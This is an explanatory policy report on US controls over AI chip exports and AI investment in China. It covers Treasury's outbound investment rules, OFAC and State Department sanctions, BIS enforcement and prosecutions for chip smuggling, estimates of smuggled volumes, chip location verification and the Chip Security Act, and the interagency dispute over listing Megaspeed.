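The Treasury also restricts American investment in Chinese AI, but OFAC doesn't run that program. The Office of Global Transactions, within the Office of Investment Security, does, according to ExecutiveGov's *Treasury Dept Finalizes Outbound Investment Security Program*. OFAC's securities list names companies whose publicly traded shares Americans may not buy. The outbound program applies based on what a company does, and it mostly covers private deals, such as venture capital and joint ventures. Investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, must be reported to the Treasury, or falls outside the rules.

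President Biden created the Outbound Investment Security Program by executive order in August 2023, and its rules took effect on January 2, 2025. Congress gave it a statutory basis through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense bill. The act's provisions last seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. The US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed in October to carry out the act, reports about 100 notifications of chip and AI investments in the program's first 21 months.

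The rules in force in December 2026 still classify AI investments by the system's purpose and the amount of computation used to train it. They prohibit investment in companies developing systems for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or any system trained with more than 10^25 operations (10^24 if trained mainly on biological sequence data). Investors must report certain other deals, including those involving systems trained with more than 10^23 operations.

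DeepSeek's V3 shows how high the main threshold is. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, a word or piece of a word. V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

If V3's training were the only test, an American could have invested in one of China's leading developers after the rules took effect, as long as the investor reported the deal, but the purpose test could still have prohibited it.

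The October proposal would abolish these distinctions by prohibiting covered investments in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, however weak or harmless. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that this includes companies that build products on someone else's model, but not those that only use a purchased system internally. For example, the prohibition would apply to a Chinese company that sells a homework helper built on an American model. The Treasury's reason is that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold" can reliably identify advanced models. That is a fair criticism of the 10^25 threshold, but it doesn't explain why the company selling a homework helper should face the same rule as DeepSeek.

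The proposal would also extend the program to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro regime. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that it provides only civil penalties, though the Treasury could force an investor to sell. The comment period ended on December 7, 2026, and nothing changes until the Treasury issues a final rule.

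### OFAC's cases involving chips and AI

OFAC has sanctioned many suppliers of chips to Russia, but the chips were mostly ordinary ones for weapons. In March 2022 it sanctioned Mikron, Russia's largest chipmaker. That October it sanctioned a procurement network that supplied Russian buyers with advanced semiconductors and microprocessors of types used in fighter aircraft and missiles, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In February 2024 it sanctioned five investment funds that, according to the US Treasury Department, sought to "underwrite" Russia's development of advanced technology. Sberbank, which develops the Russian model GigaChat, has been on the SDN List since April 2022, but OFAC listed it because it is Russia's largest bank.

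Most of the Chinese AI companies that OFAC has restricted are on the securities list. In December 2021 OFAC added SenseTime and, six days later, eight more technology firms, including the facial recognition companies Megvii, CloudWalk and Yitu. The Treasury accused them of supporting surveillance of ethnic and religious minorities, particularly the Uyghurs. These listings cut the companies off from American shareholders but didn't stop them from buying American services.

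In other cases AI was only a tool. In December 2024 OFAC designated the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise, which the Treasury accused of using generative AI to produce disinformation about the US election. In August 2025 it sanctioned two people and two companies over a scheme in which North Koreans got remote technology jobs under false identities. The Hacker News' *U.S. Treasury Sanctions DPRK IT-Worker Scheme* (2025) reports that Anthropic had found such workers depending on its model Claude to do their jobs. OFAC acted because the wages helped pay for North Korea's weapons, and it would have had the same grounds if the workers had not used AI.

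In February 2026 OFAC designated Operation Zero, a Russian broker of hacking tools that had acquired at least eight tools stolen from a US company. According to HSToday's *Treasury Imposes Cyber Related Sanctions on Russian and UAE Individuals, Entities*, the broker had also sought ways to extract data that people upload to AI applications. The State Department sanctioned Operation Zero in parallel under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), the first use of that law. PAIPA covers people who knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to the United States.

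The case closest to frontier AI came on October 19, 2026, when the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities under PAIPA. One was Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing Google's AI secrets. The others were the startup investor MiraclePlus and three affiliates. State accused MiraclePlus of giving Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

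OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) places the entities on the Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List rather than the SDN List. A company that searched only the SDN List would miss them, even though the notice blocks their property and prohibits all transactions except imports of goods. OFAC also issued a license to wind down existing business until January 19, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

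These cases are few for an agency that has sanctioned thousands of people and companies. OFAC is not publicly known to have made anyone an SDN for diverting advanced AI chips to China, or to have designated a leading Chinese AI developer for its models. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for Chinese firms that covertly distill American models on an industrial scale (Güldoğan 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*).

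### Why OFAC has done less than BIS

An SDN listing of a large company would hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI. If OFAC designated Alibaba, American funds would be unable to sell their shares in it, and American shops that buy goods through its website would lose their supplier. BIS can cut off Alibaba's chips without causing either problem. OFAC saw how far the damage from a listing can spread when it designated the Russian aluminum producer Rusal in April 2018. Aluminum prices rose by around 30 percent within two weeks. OFAC repeatedly extended the deadline for winding down business with Rusal, and removed it from the list in January 2019 after its main owner, Oleg Deripaska, agreed to reduce his stake.

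China can also retaliate. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and a 2021 law lets Chinese companies sue those who help to enforce foreign sanctions against them. A foreign bank with offices in New York and Shanghai could be punished in either country for obeying the other's law. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that Beijing promised "necessary measures" even over the action against Zhisuan and four investment entities. China objects to Entity List additions too, but those don't force its banks to choose between serving a customer and keeping access to dollars.

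The existing executive orders are also a poor fit. No published order includes the diversion of AI chips as a criterion. The cyber order and PAIPA both depend on theft, which makes distillation a difficult case. The Treasury would have to show that a developer's trade secrets can be stolen through answers the developer sold to its users. Using false identities to get those answers supports the accusation of theft, but US trade secret law generally permits reverse engineering. The President could remove this obstacle by signing a new order with suitable criteria, so it is more a choice than a legal limit.

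Financial damage is a much weaker objection to sanctioning middlemen. If a Singaporean data center company like Megaspeed lost its bank accounts, it could barely pay its staff or its electricity bill, but few Americans would notice. However, Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The risk of diversion that BIS cited would also not be enough for OFAC, which would need an order that covered the company's conduct and enough evidence to meet the order's criteria.

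## How the controls are enforced and how much leaks

Most AI chips leave the United States without an official inspecting them. The exporter files an electronic declaration, and if the sale needs no license, that may be all the government receives. BIS therefore relies on sellers to notice suspicious orders and on its own agents to find what sellers miss or hide.

### From the seller's checks to a prosecution

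BIS publishes lists of *red flags*, facts that should make a seller suspicious. In May 2025 it told chip sellers to be wary of customers that had bought no advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, and of data centers that could not confirm they had the power and cooling to run the chips they had ordered. If a seller ships without resolving a red flag, BIS can treat the seller as having known about the violation.

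Another rule forbids anyone from financing, forwarding or repairing an item they know was exported illegally. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Nvidia calling diversion "a losing proposition", partly because the company doesn't service smuggled systems. But Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips.

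A license may specify where the servers must stay, forbid resale or require the buyer to accept inspections, and breaking a condition is a violation in itself. Most sales to Malaysia and Singapore needed no license until November 2026, so BIS could not set such conditions on them. A California businessman, Greg Lui, allegedly sent servers to China through those two countries, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

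BIS also visits some buyers. An officer may look into a proposed buyer before BIS decides on the application (a *pre-license check*) or look for the goods after delivery (a *post-shipment verification*). BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and only 54 of them took place before shipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*.

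The Commerce Department's inspector general, Commerce OIG (2026), reported in June that post-shipment verifications cover less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. Such a small sample could still be useful if BIS chose the riskiest shipments, but an audit of the controls on Russia and Belarus by Commerce OIG found weaknesses in how BIS selected shipments, rated the results and pursued likely violators. US officers also need the cooperation of China's Commerce Ministry to visit a company in mainland China. If a foreign government keeps blocking a check, BIS can put the company on the Entity List.

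If a check or a tip points to a violation, BIS special agents investigate. They can subpoena records and testimony, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena if a company refuses. They can also detain goods and make arrests. Mondaq reports 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal year 2025. These powers are much less effective against someone like a broker in Kuala Lumpur who has no property in the United States and doesn't plan to travel there.

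BIS can act against such a broker with a *temporary denial order* if it shows that a violation is imminent. It can issue the order without first hearing from the broker. The order usually lasts 180 days, and BIS can renew it. It bars the broker from taking part in any transaction involving items subject to the EAR, and bars other companies from supplying the broker with them. BIS can also deny export privileges for longer after a conviction or as part of a settlement.

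Many investigations end with a warning. In fiscal year 2025, BIS sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative cases, which can end in civil penalties. In most civil cases BIS doesn't have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the rules. When the evidence suggests a willful violation, BIS refers the case to the Justice Department, which must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

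### The maximum penalties

The maximum civil penalty per violation under both ECRA and IEEPA is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount, whichever is greater. As of the January 2025 inflation adjustment, the fixed amount is about $374,000 under ECRA and about $378,000 under IEEPA. For willful violations, both laws allow up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million.

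OFAC has more time than BIS to bring a case. In 2024 Congress extended the limitation period for IEEPA violations from five years to ten, but it left the period for export control violations at five. David Peters, the assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement, asked Congress in February 2026 to allow ten years under ECRA too, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

A large manufacturer that illegally ships $10 million of servers risks a civil penalty of $20 million and the loss of its export business. These penalties deter a shell company less, because it can stop responding to the authorities. The main deterrent for the people behind it is prison, which depends on US authorities being able to arrest them.

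### BIS's staff and budget

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal year 2026, to cover licensing and rulemaking as well as enforcement. The administration requested $450 million for 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $414.2 million in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counted 247 positions in BIS's enforcement arm, 76 more than at the start of the period it studied, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), BIS said each agent had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, far more than agents at comparable agencies.

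BIS has 25 export control officers abroad and wants more than 65, along with 290 new special agents, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Officers posted abroad carried out about 88 percent of the checks in fiscal year 2025, or roughly 1,620. With 25 officers, that is about 65 each, or a little more than one a week. They have to check machine tools, aircraft parts and every other controlled product as well as chips.

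Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Congress new agents would pay for themselves through fines. That may be true of agents who investigate large companies, but it is a poor argument for hiring agents to investigate smugglers, because an agent could spend a year tracing servers through three shell companies, stop a very large shipment and collect almost nothing.

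### The chip-smuggling prosecutions

The Justice Department announced four major cases between November 2025 and October 2026. The charges in the table are allegations, except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

| Defendants | Goods in the case | What reached China, according to prosecutors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global (Texas) | $160.8 million of H100s and H200s that Hsu bought or tried to buy | About $50 million | Both pleaded guilty |
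| Mathew Ho, Brian Raymond, Tony Li and Harry Chen (Florida) | 400 A100s, 50 H200s and ten HP supercomputers | The 400 A100s | Charged in November 2025 |
| Wally Liaw, Steven Chang and Willy Sun (New York) | $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers | At least $510 million in about three weeks | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is a fugitive |
| Greg Lui (California) | More than $300 million of servers | More than $300 million | Charged in October 2026 |

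Hsu bought his chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them under labels such as "adapter modules". KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney as saying that Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources" and was funded by more than $50 million in transfers linked to China. Only about $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, although news reports often give $160 million as the amount smuggled.

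Prosecutors announced charges against two other men at the same time. They accused Fanyue Gong of hiring workers in New Jersey to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and Benlin Yuan of helping to recruit inspectors for the mislabeled goods and telling them not to reveal that the goods were going to China. Agents had seized more than $30 million of equipment from warehouses in New Jersey.

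The Florida defendants allegedly used a front company called Janford Realtor. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, reports that agents stopped the 50 H200s, as does the Justice Department's announcement. Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, counts them among the chips that got through.

Prosecutors say Lui gave US manufacturers false documents about where the servers were going. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) mentions shipments through third countries. NDTV Profit describes one order of 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million.

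The Super Micro case is by far the largest. Liaw co-founded the company, Chang managed sales in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker. According to the indictment, they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers, repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on to China. The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. The $510 million covers only servers allegedly diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, so the total diverted could be much higher. The $510 million alone is more than twice BIS's annual budget.

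The group allegedly also deceived a Commerce Department inspector. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* describes how Sun and another broker set up thousands of non-working "dummy" servers in a warehouse and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto them. An inspector who counted boxes and read labels could have concluded that everything was in order. To detect the fraud, the inspector would have had to switch on some servers and compare the identity codes in their chips with Nvidia's records.

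The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice. The court set Liaw's trial for November 2. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says that the men broke its policies and that it is cooperating. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the servers ended up with Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

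### The settlements with Cadence and Applied Materials

BIS's largest recent penalties concern the design and manufacture of chips, not smuggled AI processors. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. It agreed to pay the Justice Department and BIS more than $140 million in total, including $95 million to BIS. Its Chinese subsidiary had supplied the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List, under another name. BIS described the recipients as significant to China's nuclear weapons program.

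Applied Materials, a US chip equipment maker, settled with BIS for $252 million in February 2026. BIS had accused it of sending machines worth about $126 million to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without licenses, through a subsidiary in South Korea. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the machines. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* also lists a $36 million settlement with Bosch, the German engineering company, over microelectronics and automotive software diverted to a company on the Entity List.

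Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, presents these cases as part of a change in policy. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that penalties had been "anemic" before the Trump administration. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but the 2024 total was unusually low. In April 2023, BIS fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei, more than either Cadence or Applied Materials paid.

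A single case also accounts for most of the civil penalties in each recent period. Cadence paid $95 million of the $108 million that BIS imposed in fiscal year 2025, and Applied Materials accounts for $252 million of the roughly $258 million from the first six and a half months of fiscal year 2026. The annual totals therefore depend mainly on when a big case ends, which makes them a poor measure of how well BIS is stopping smugglers. The rise in indictments and arrests, from 112 to 162, is better evidence that enforcement has increased, though those counts cover every kind of controlled product.

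### How many chips get through

Estimates of smuggling into China differ partly because they count different things. In the best-known one, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. They relied largely on public evidence, including press reports about smuggling networks. The range is wide largely because they had to judge how much of the trade that evidence missed.

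In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government tightened controls that April. It based this figure on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. The figure leaves out sales by dealers the reporters never found, and it could count the same server twice if one dealer sold it to another.

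C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified only $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia processors moving along regional trade routes in transactions from 2022 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The group also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, but the purchases don't by themselves show that the hardware was diverted. The $13.4 million is certainly far too low as an estimate of all smuggling, since Hsu alone got about $50 million of chips to China. Searches of trade records tend to miss the most carefully mislabeled shipments.

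Dennis totals the amounts in the four prosecutions at roughly $974 million. That includes chips that agents stopped, and for the Florida case it counts the payments the defendants received rather than the value of the chips. Replacing the $160.8 million in the Texas case with the $50 million that reached China lowers the total to about $864 million, most of it unproven. This is probably the most solid figure for known cases, but it excludes undetected smuggling.

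Lui's order allows a rough conversion between chips and dollars. If each server held eight H100s, the usual number, he paid about $35,000 per chip:

$7.6 million ÷ (27 × 8) ≈ $35,000

At that price, the central estimate of 140,000 chips would be worth about $4.9 billion, and the Financial Times figure would represent about 28,000 chips in three months, or 114,000 a year. The two estimates are roughly consistent, although they cover different years and newer chips cost more. The low estimate of 10,000 chips looks doubtful if the charges against Lui are true. His servers alone would account for about 8,500 chips, though he allegedly shipped some of them in 2023.

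BIS has done little to narrow the range of estimates. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the November rule named five countries as diversion risks without setting out the evidence for each. None of the estimates covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Proving where a chip is

Chip location verification would give BIS evidence that doesn't depend on labels or paperwork. A trusted server sends a chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

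maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a trusted server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. It cannot be in mainland China or Hainan, which are more than 1,800 kilometers away. The true distance is probably much less than 1,500 kilometers, because signals in optical fiber travel at only about two thirds of the speed of light and network equipment delays them further.

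A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so he can only make the chip seem farther away. A slow reply therefore proves very little, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer could be in Shanghai or behind a congested connection in Johor. The test is also harder near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from China, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive in less than a millisecond to rule China out.

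The method also depends on the key staying secret. Someone who copied the key out of a chip could use it to pass the test from a cheap computer in Singapore while the chip itself worked in Shenzhen. And the test can't show who is using a chip, so a server in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would pass.

Nvidia's version is Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install on their servers to send information about the chips to an Nvidia service. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), citing Reuters, says that communication times with Nvidia's servers can reveal which country a chip is in. The program can't switch chips off. It was originally voluntary, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use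 it.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to adopt the program. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, these companies will have to let Nvidia verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS inspections, and Nvidia will also make its own site visits. The program already covers more than 100,000 chips, which is still fewer than the central estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 alone.

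TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will verify locations. The program runs on Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but it can cryptographically confirm that a chip is genuine only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 and H200 appear in all four of the major prosecutions.

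A smuggler in China will not install the reporting program, so the most useful warning would be chips that stop reporting. If 500 chips in Malaysia reported every day for a month and then all stopped, Nvidia or BIS would have good reason to send someone to look. This works only if every buyer has to report, because chips that never reported would not trigger this warning.

### The Chip Security Act

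The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Under the committee's text, Commerce would have one year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to check whether someone has diverted them. Companies would also have to report unauthorized movements and changes of end user.

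The committee's version of the bill would allow periodic inspections at the buyer's premises instead of signals from the chip, although supporters often describe the bill as requiring location verification. Commerce would decide which methods to require and could waive some requirements if they threatened US competitiveness.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him otherwise. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalls their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the report. But after the company's November announcement,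 it is hard to argue that location checks are infeasible for its own recent chips. It is still reasonable to object that they are untested against determined smugglers.

Industry's other main concern is that foreign customers may hesitate to buy a chip that sends its location to an American company, especially if they suspect that the US government could use the same channel to shut the chip down. The bill's supporters can answer that checking a chip's location doesn't require the power to disable it, and that the bill doesn't demand that power. That addresses the fear of a kill switch, but a foreign defense ministry may still not want a US company to know where its servers are.

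Some critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections needn't be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case make this criticism persuasive. Rehman also thinks one year is too long to wait for the requirement.

Congress could pass the bill before the end of the year. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include it in the annual defense bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill.

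If the act becomes law and Commerce requires signals from chips, BIS will learn about many more suspicious cases. A chip that stops reporting in Johor might be broken, switched off or being smuggled to Shenzhen. Someone would have to check in person, and BIS has 25 officers abroad.

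## How agencies set the agenda by drafting, listing and delaying

In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected a Megaspeed site in Singapore and interviewed the company's chief executive. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List seventeen months later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted the listing for several of those months but could not get it.

If he is right, they ran into another agency's *agenda-setting power*, the power to decide which rules, listings and licenses officials draft, put to a decision, publish or leave waiting. An agency with this power can shape policy even when most of the government disagrees.

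### Drafting, proposing, licensing and waiting

An agency that drafts a rule chooses the thresholds and exceptions, and the other departments mostly react to its text. Proposing a listing lets an agency pick the company the others must vote on, and deciding a license application lets it settle whether one sale goes ahead and on what conditions. An agency can also leave a matter undecided, which keeps the existing policy in force without anyone having to defend it.

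Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analyzed the drafter's advantage in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, one body makes a proposal and the voters can only accept or reject it. A voter who wants policy m accepts a proposal x if it is at least as close to m as the status quo, q:

|x − m| ≤ |q − m|

Suppose we rate chip controls from 0 (none) to 10 (a complete ban). The current rule is a 2, Commerce wants a 3, and most other departments want an 8. If they can only accept or reject Commerce's draft, they accept the 3, because it is closer to an 8 than the current rule is. If they can rewrite the draft, they turn it into an 8. Commerce prefers a 2 to an 8, so in that case its best move is to send no draft.

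Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described this kind of power in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They argued that influential people can keep an issue from coming up for decision, and that a researcher who studies only decisions will miss this. But inaction is hard to interpret. An agency may do nothing because it wants to block a measure, because it lacks staff, or because the President prefers to wait.

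Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, treats government decisions as the result of bargaining among officials. It uses "action channels" to mean the established procedures that determine who takes part and with what advantages. Hugo Meijer's *Trading with the Enemy* (2016), a history of US export controls on China, describes a long contest between officials who wanted to restrict technology and others who wanted US companies to sell it and stay ahead by innovating faster. Licenses, listings and rules each have their own action channel, so the contest takes a different form for each.

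### How a license dispute can reach the President

Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in December 1995, lets the State, Defense and Energy Departments review any license application that Commerce receives. Commerce has nine days to act on an application or refer it to them. The departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If a department misses the deadline, the order treats it as having no objection to Commerce's decision.

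When the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, on which all four have representatives. For most applications, the committee's chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, considers the departments' views and decides without a vote within 14 days. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of officials at the assistant secretary level, which decides by majority vote within 11 days. A department that objects to that decision has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of the department heads, which also decides by majority vote within 11 days. A department head who loses there has five days to appeal to the President.

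The time limits add up to exactly the total that the order allows:

9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5 = 90 days

Commerce chairs all three bodies. If a company applied to sell H200s to a data center in Malaysia, and State, Defense and Energy all recommended denial, the chair of the Operating Committee could still approve the sale. The other departments would win an appeal by three votes to one, but one of them would have to file it within five days, signed by a Senate-confirmed official or someone acting in such a post. A department with mild objections to forty applications can't ask an assistant secretary to sign appeals against all of them.

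A decision can also take longer than the 90 days because BIS's regulations stop the clock while, for example, an applicant supplies missing information or officials check the buyer. An applicant who waits longer than 90 days doesn't automatically get a license. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck because of turmoil at BIS.

### The votes on the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the Entity List. Its procedures are in a supplement to part 744 of the EAR. The members are Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. Commerce chairs this committee too. Any member can propose a change to the list by sending it to the chair. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair first circulates the proposal, unless the members unanimously agree to wait.

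A majority can add a company, but removing one or modifying its entry takes a unanimous vote. When all five departments take part, three can list a company over the objections of the other two, and any one can later block its removal in the committee. Members that lose a vote can appeal to the same two higher bodies and then to the President, under the time limits for licenses.

Alibaba may soon test the rule on removal. When BIS listed Megaspeed, it also listed Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. Apex lent money in 2024 to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and promises to use every legal avenue. If it asks the committee to remove Apex, a single department can block the request,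 but a department that favors removal could then appeal to the Advisory Committee, where a majority is enough.

| Decision | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a rule | Commerce, after consulting other departments | None | The old rule stays in force |
| Add a company to the Entity List | A majority of the committee | 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal | The company stays off the list |
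| Remove a company from the Entity List | The committee, unanimously | 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal | The company stays on the list |
| Grant a license | The Operating Committee's chair, subject to appeal | 90 days, with pauses | The sale can't go ahead |

Delay can therefore tighten or loosen controls in effect. A seller can't ship its chips while its license application is pending at BIS, but when BIS delays a proposed listing, sellers that need no license can keep shipping. An official who wants to avoid offending either China or Nvidia can do so more easily by delaying a listing, because that lets the trade continue.

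### Two years of the Megaspeed case

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and handed the lead to the Justice Department some time after the inspection in June 2025. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, points out that the two departments' joint statement of November 16, 2026 did not give the date of the handover. It also recounts a report that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025, after they had declined a meeting, and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had led him to believe that Nvidia could speak with them. The New York Times reported that Justice later asked the agents to pause their work.

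Some former officials allege that Commerce's leaders obstructed such investigations. Townhall's *Jensen Huang Faced Four Hours of Questions. Now Sen. Jim Banks Wants* (2026) relays a CBS News report that investigators of Nvidia exports became so frustrated with interference from Secretary Lutnick and others that they began sending cases to the FBI. One former official told CBS that "cases died inside Commerce". Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation of interference "completely false". A person familiar with the Megaspeed investigation also denied that Nvidia had intervened in it, according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). All of these sources are anonymous except Lutnick's spokesman.

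Officials and legislators had sought action for more than a year before the listing. Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026) reports that in October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, asked Lutnick to investigate Megaspeed. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also dates the first national security warnings to that fall. Townhall reports that the Treasury recommended the listing in a classified memo in May 2026.

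The disagreement became public in November, during a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed in which Nvidia's chief executive resigned and returned eleven days later. On November 13 Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had favored the listing for months. "But Commerce has the pen," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls for Nvidia*. He added that the government already had all the authority it needed. According to the Associated Press, he also said his deputy had been "pushing this for months".

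Commerce maintains that its agents followed procedure. Its joint statement with Justice described the investigation in detail and took credit for charging seventeen people in six chip-smuggling cases. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the statement did not mention the Entity List. It therefore did not answer Bessent's accusation that Commerce had failed to list the company, because senior officials can hold up a listing even when agents investigate properly.

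Megaspeed had known since the June 2025 visit that BIS was investigating, so Commerce had less reason to fear that a listing would harm the criminal investigation by warning the company, which could then destroy records. Commerce also did not need to wait for a conviction. The committee needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company is involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

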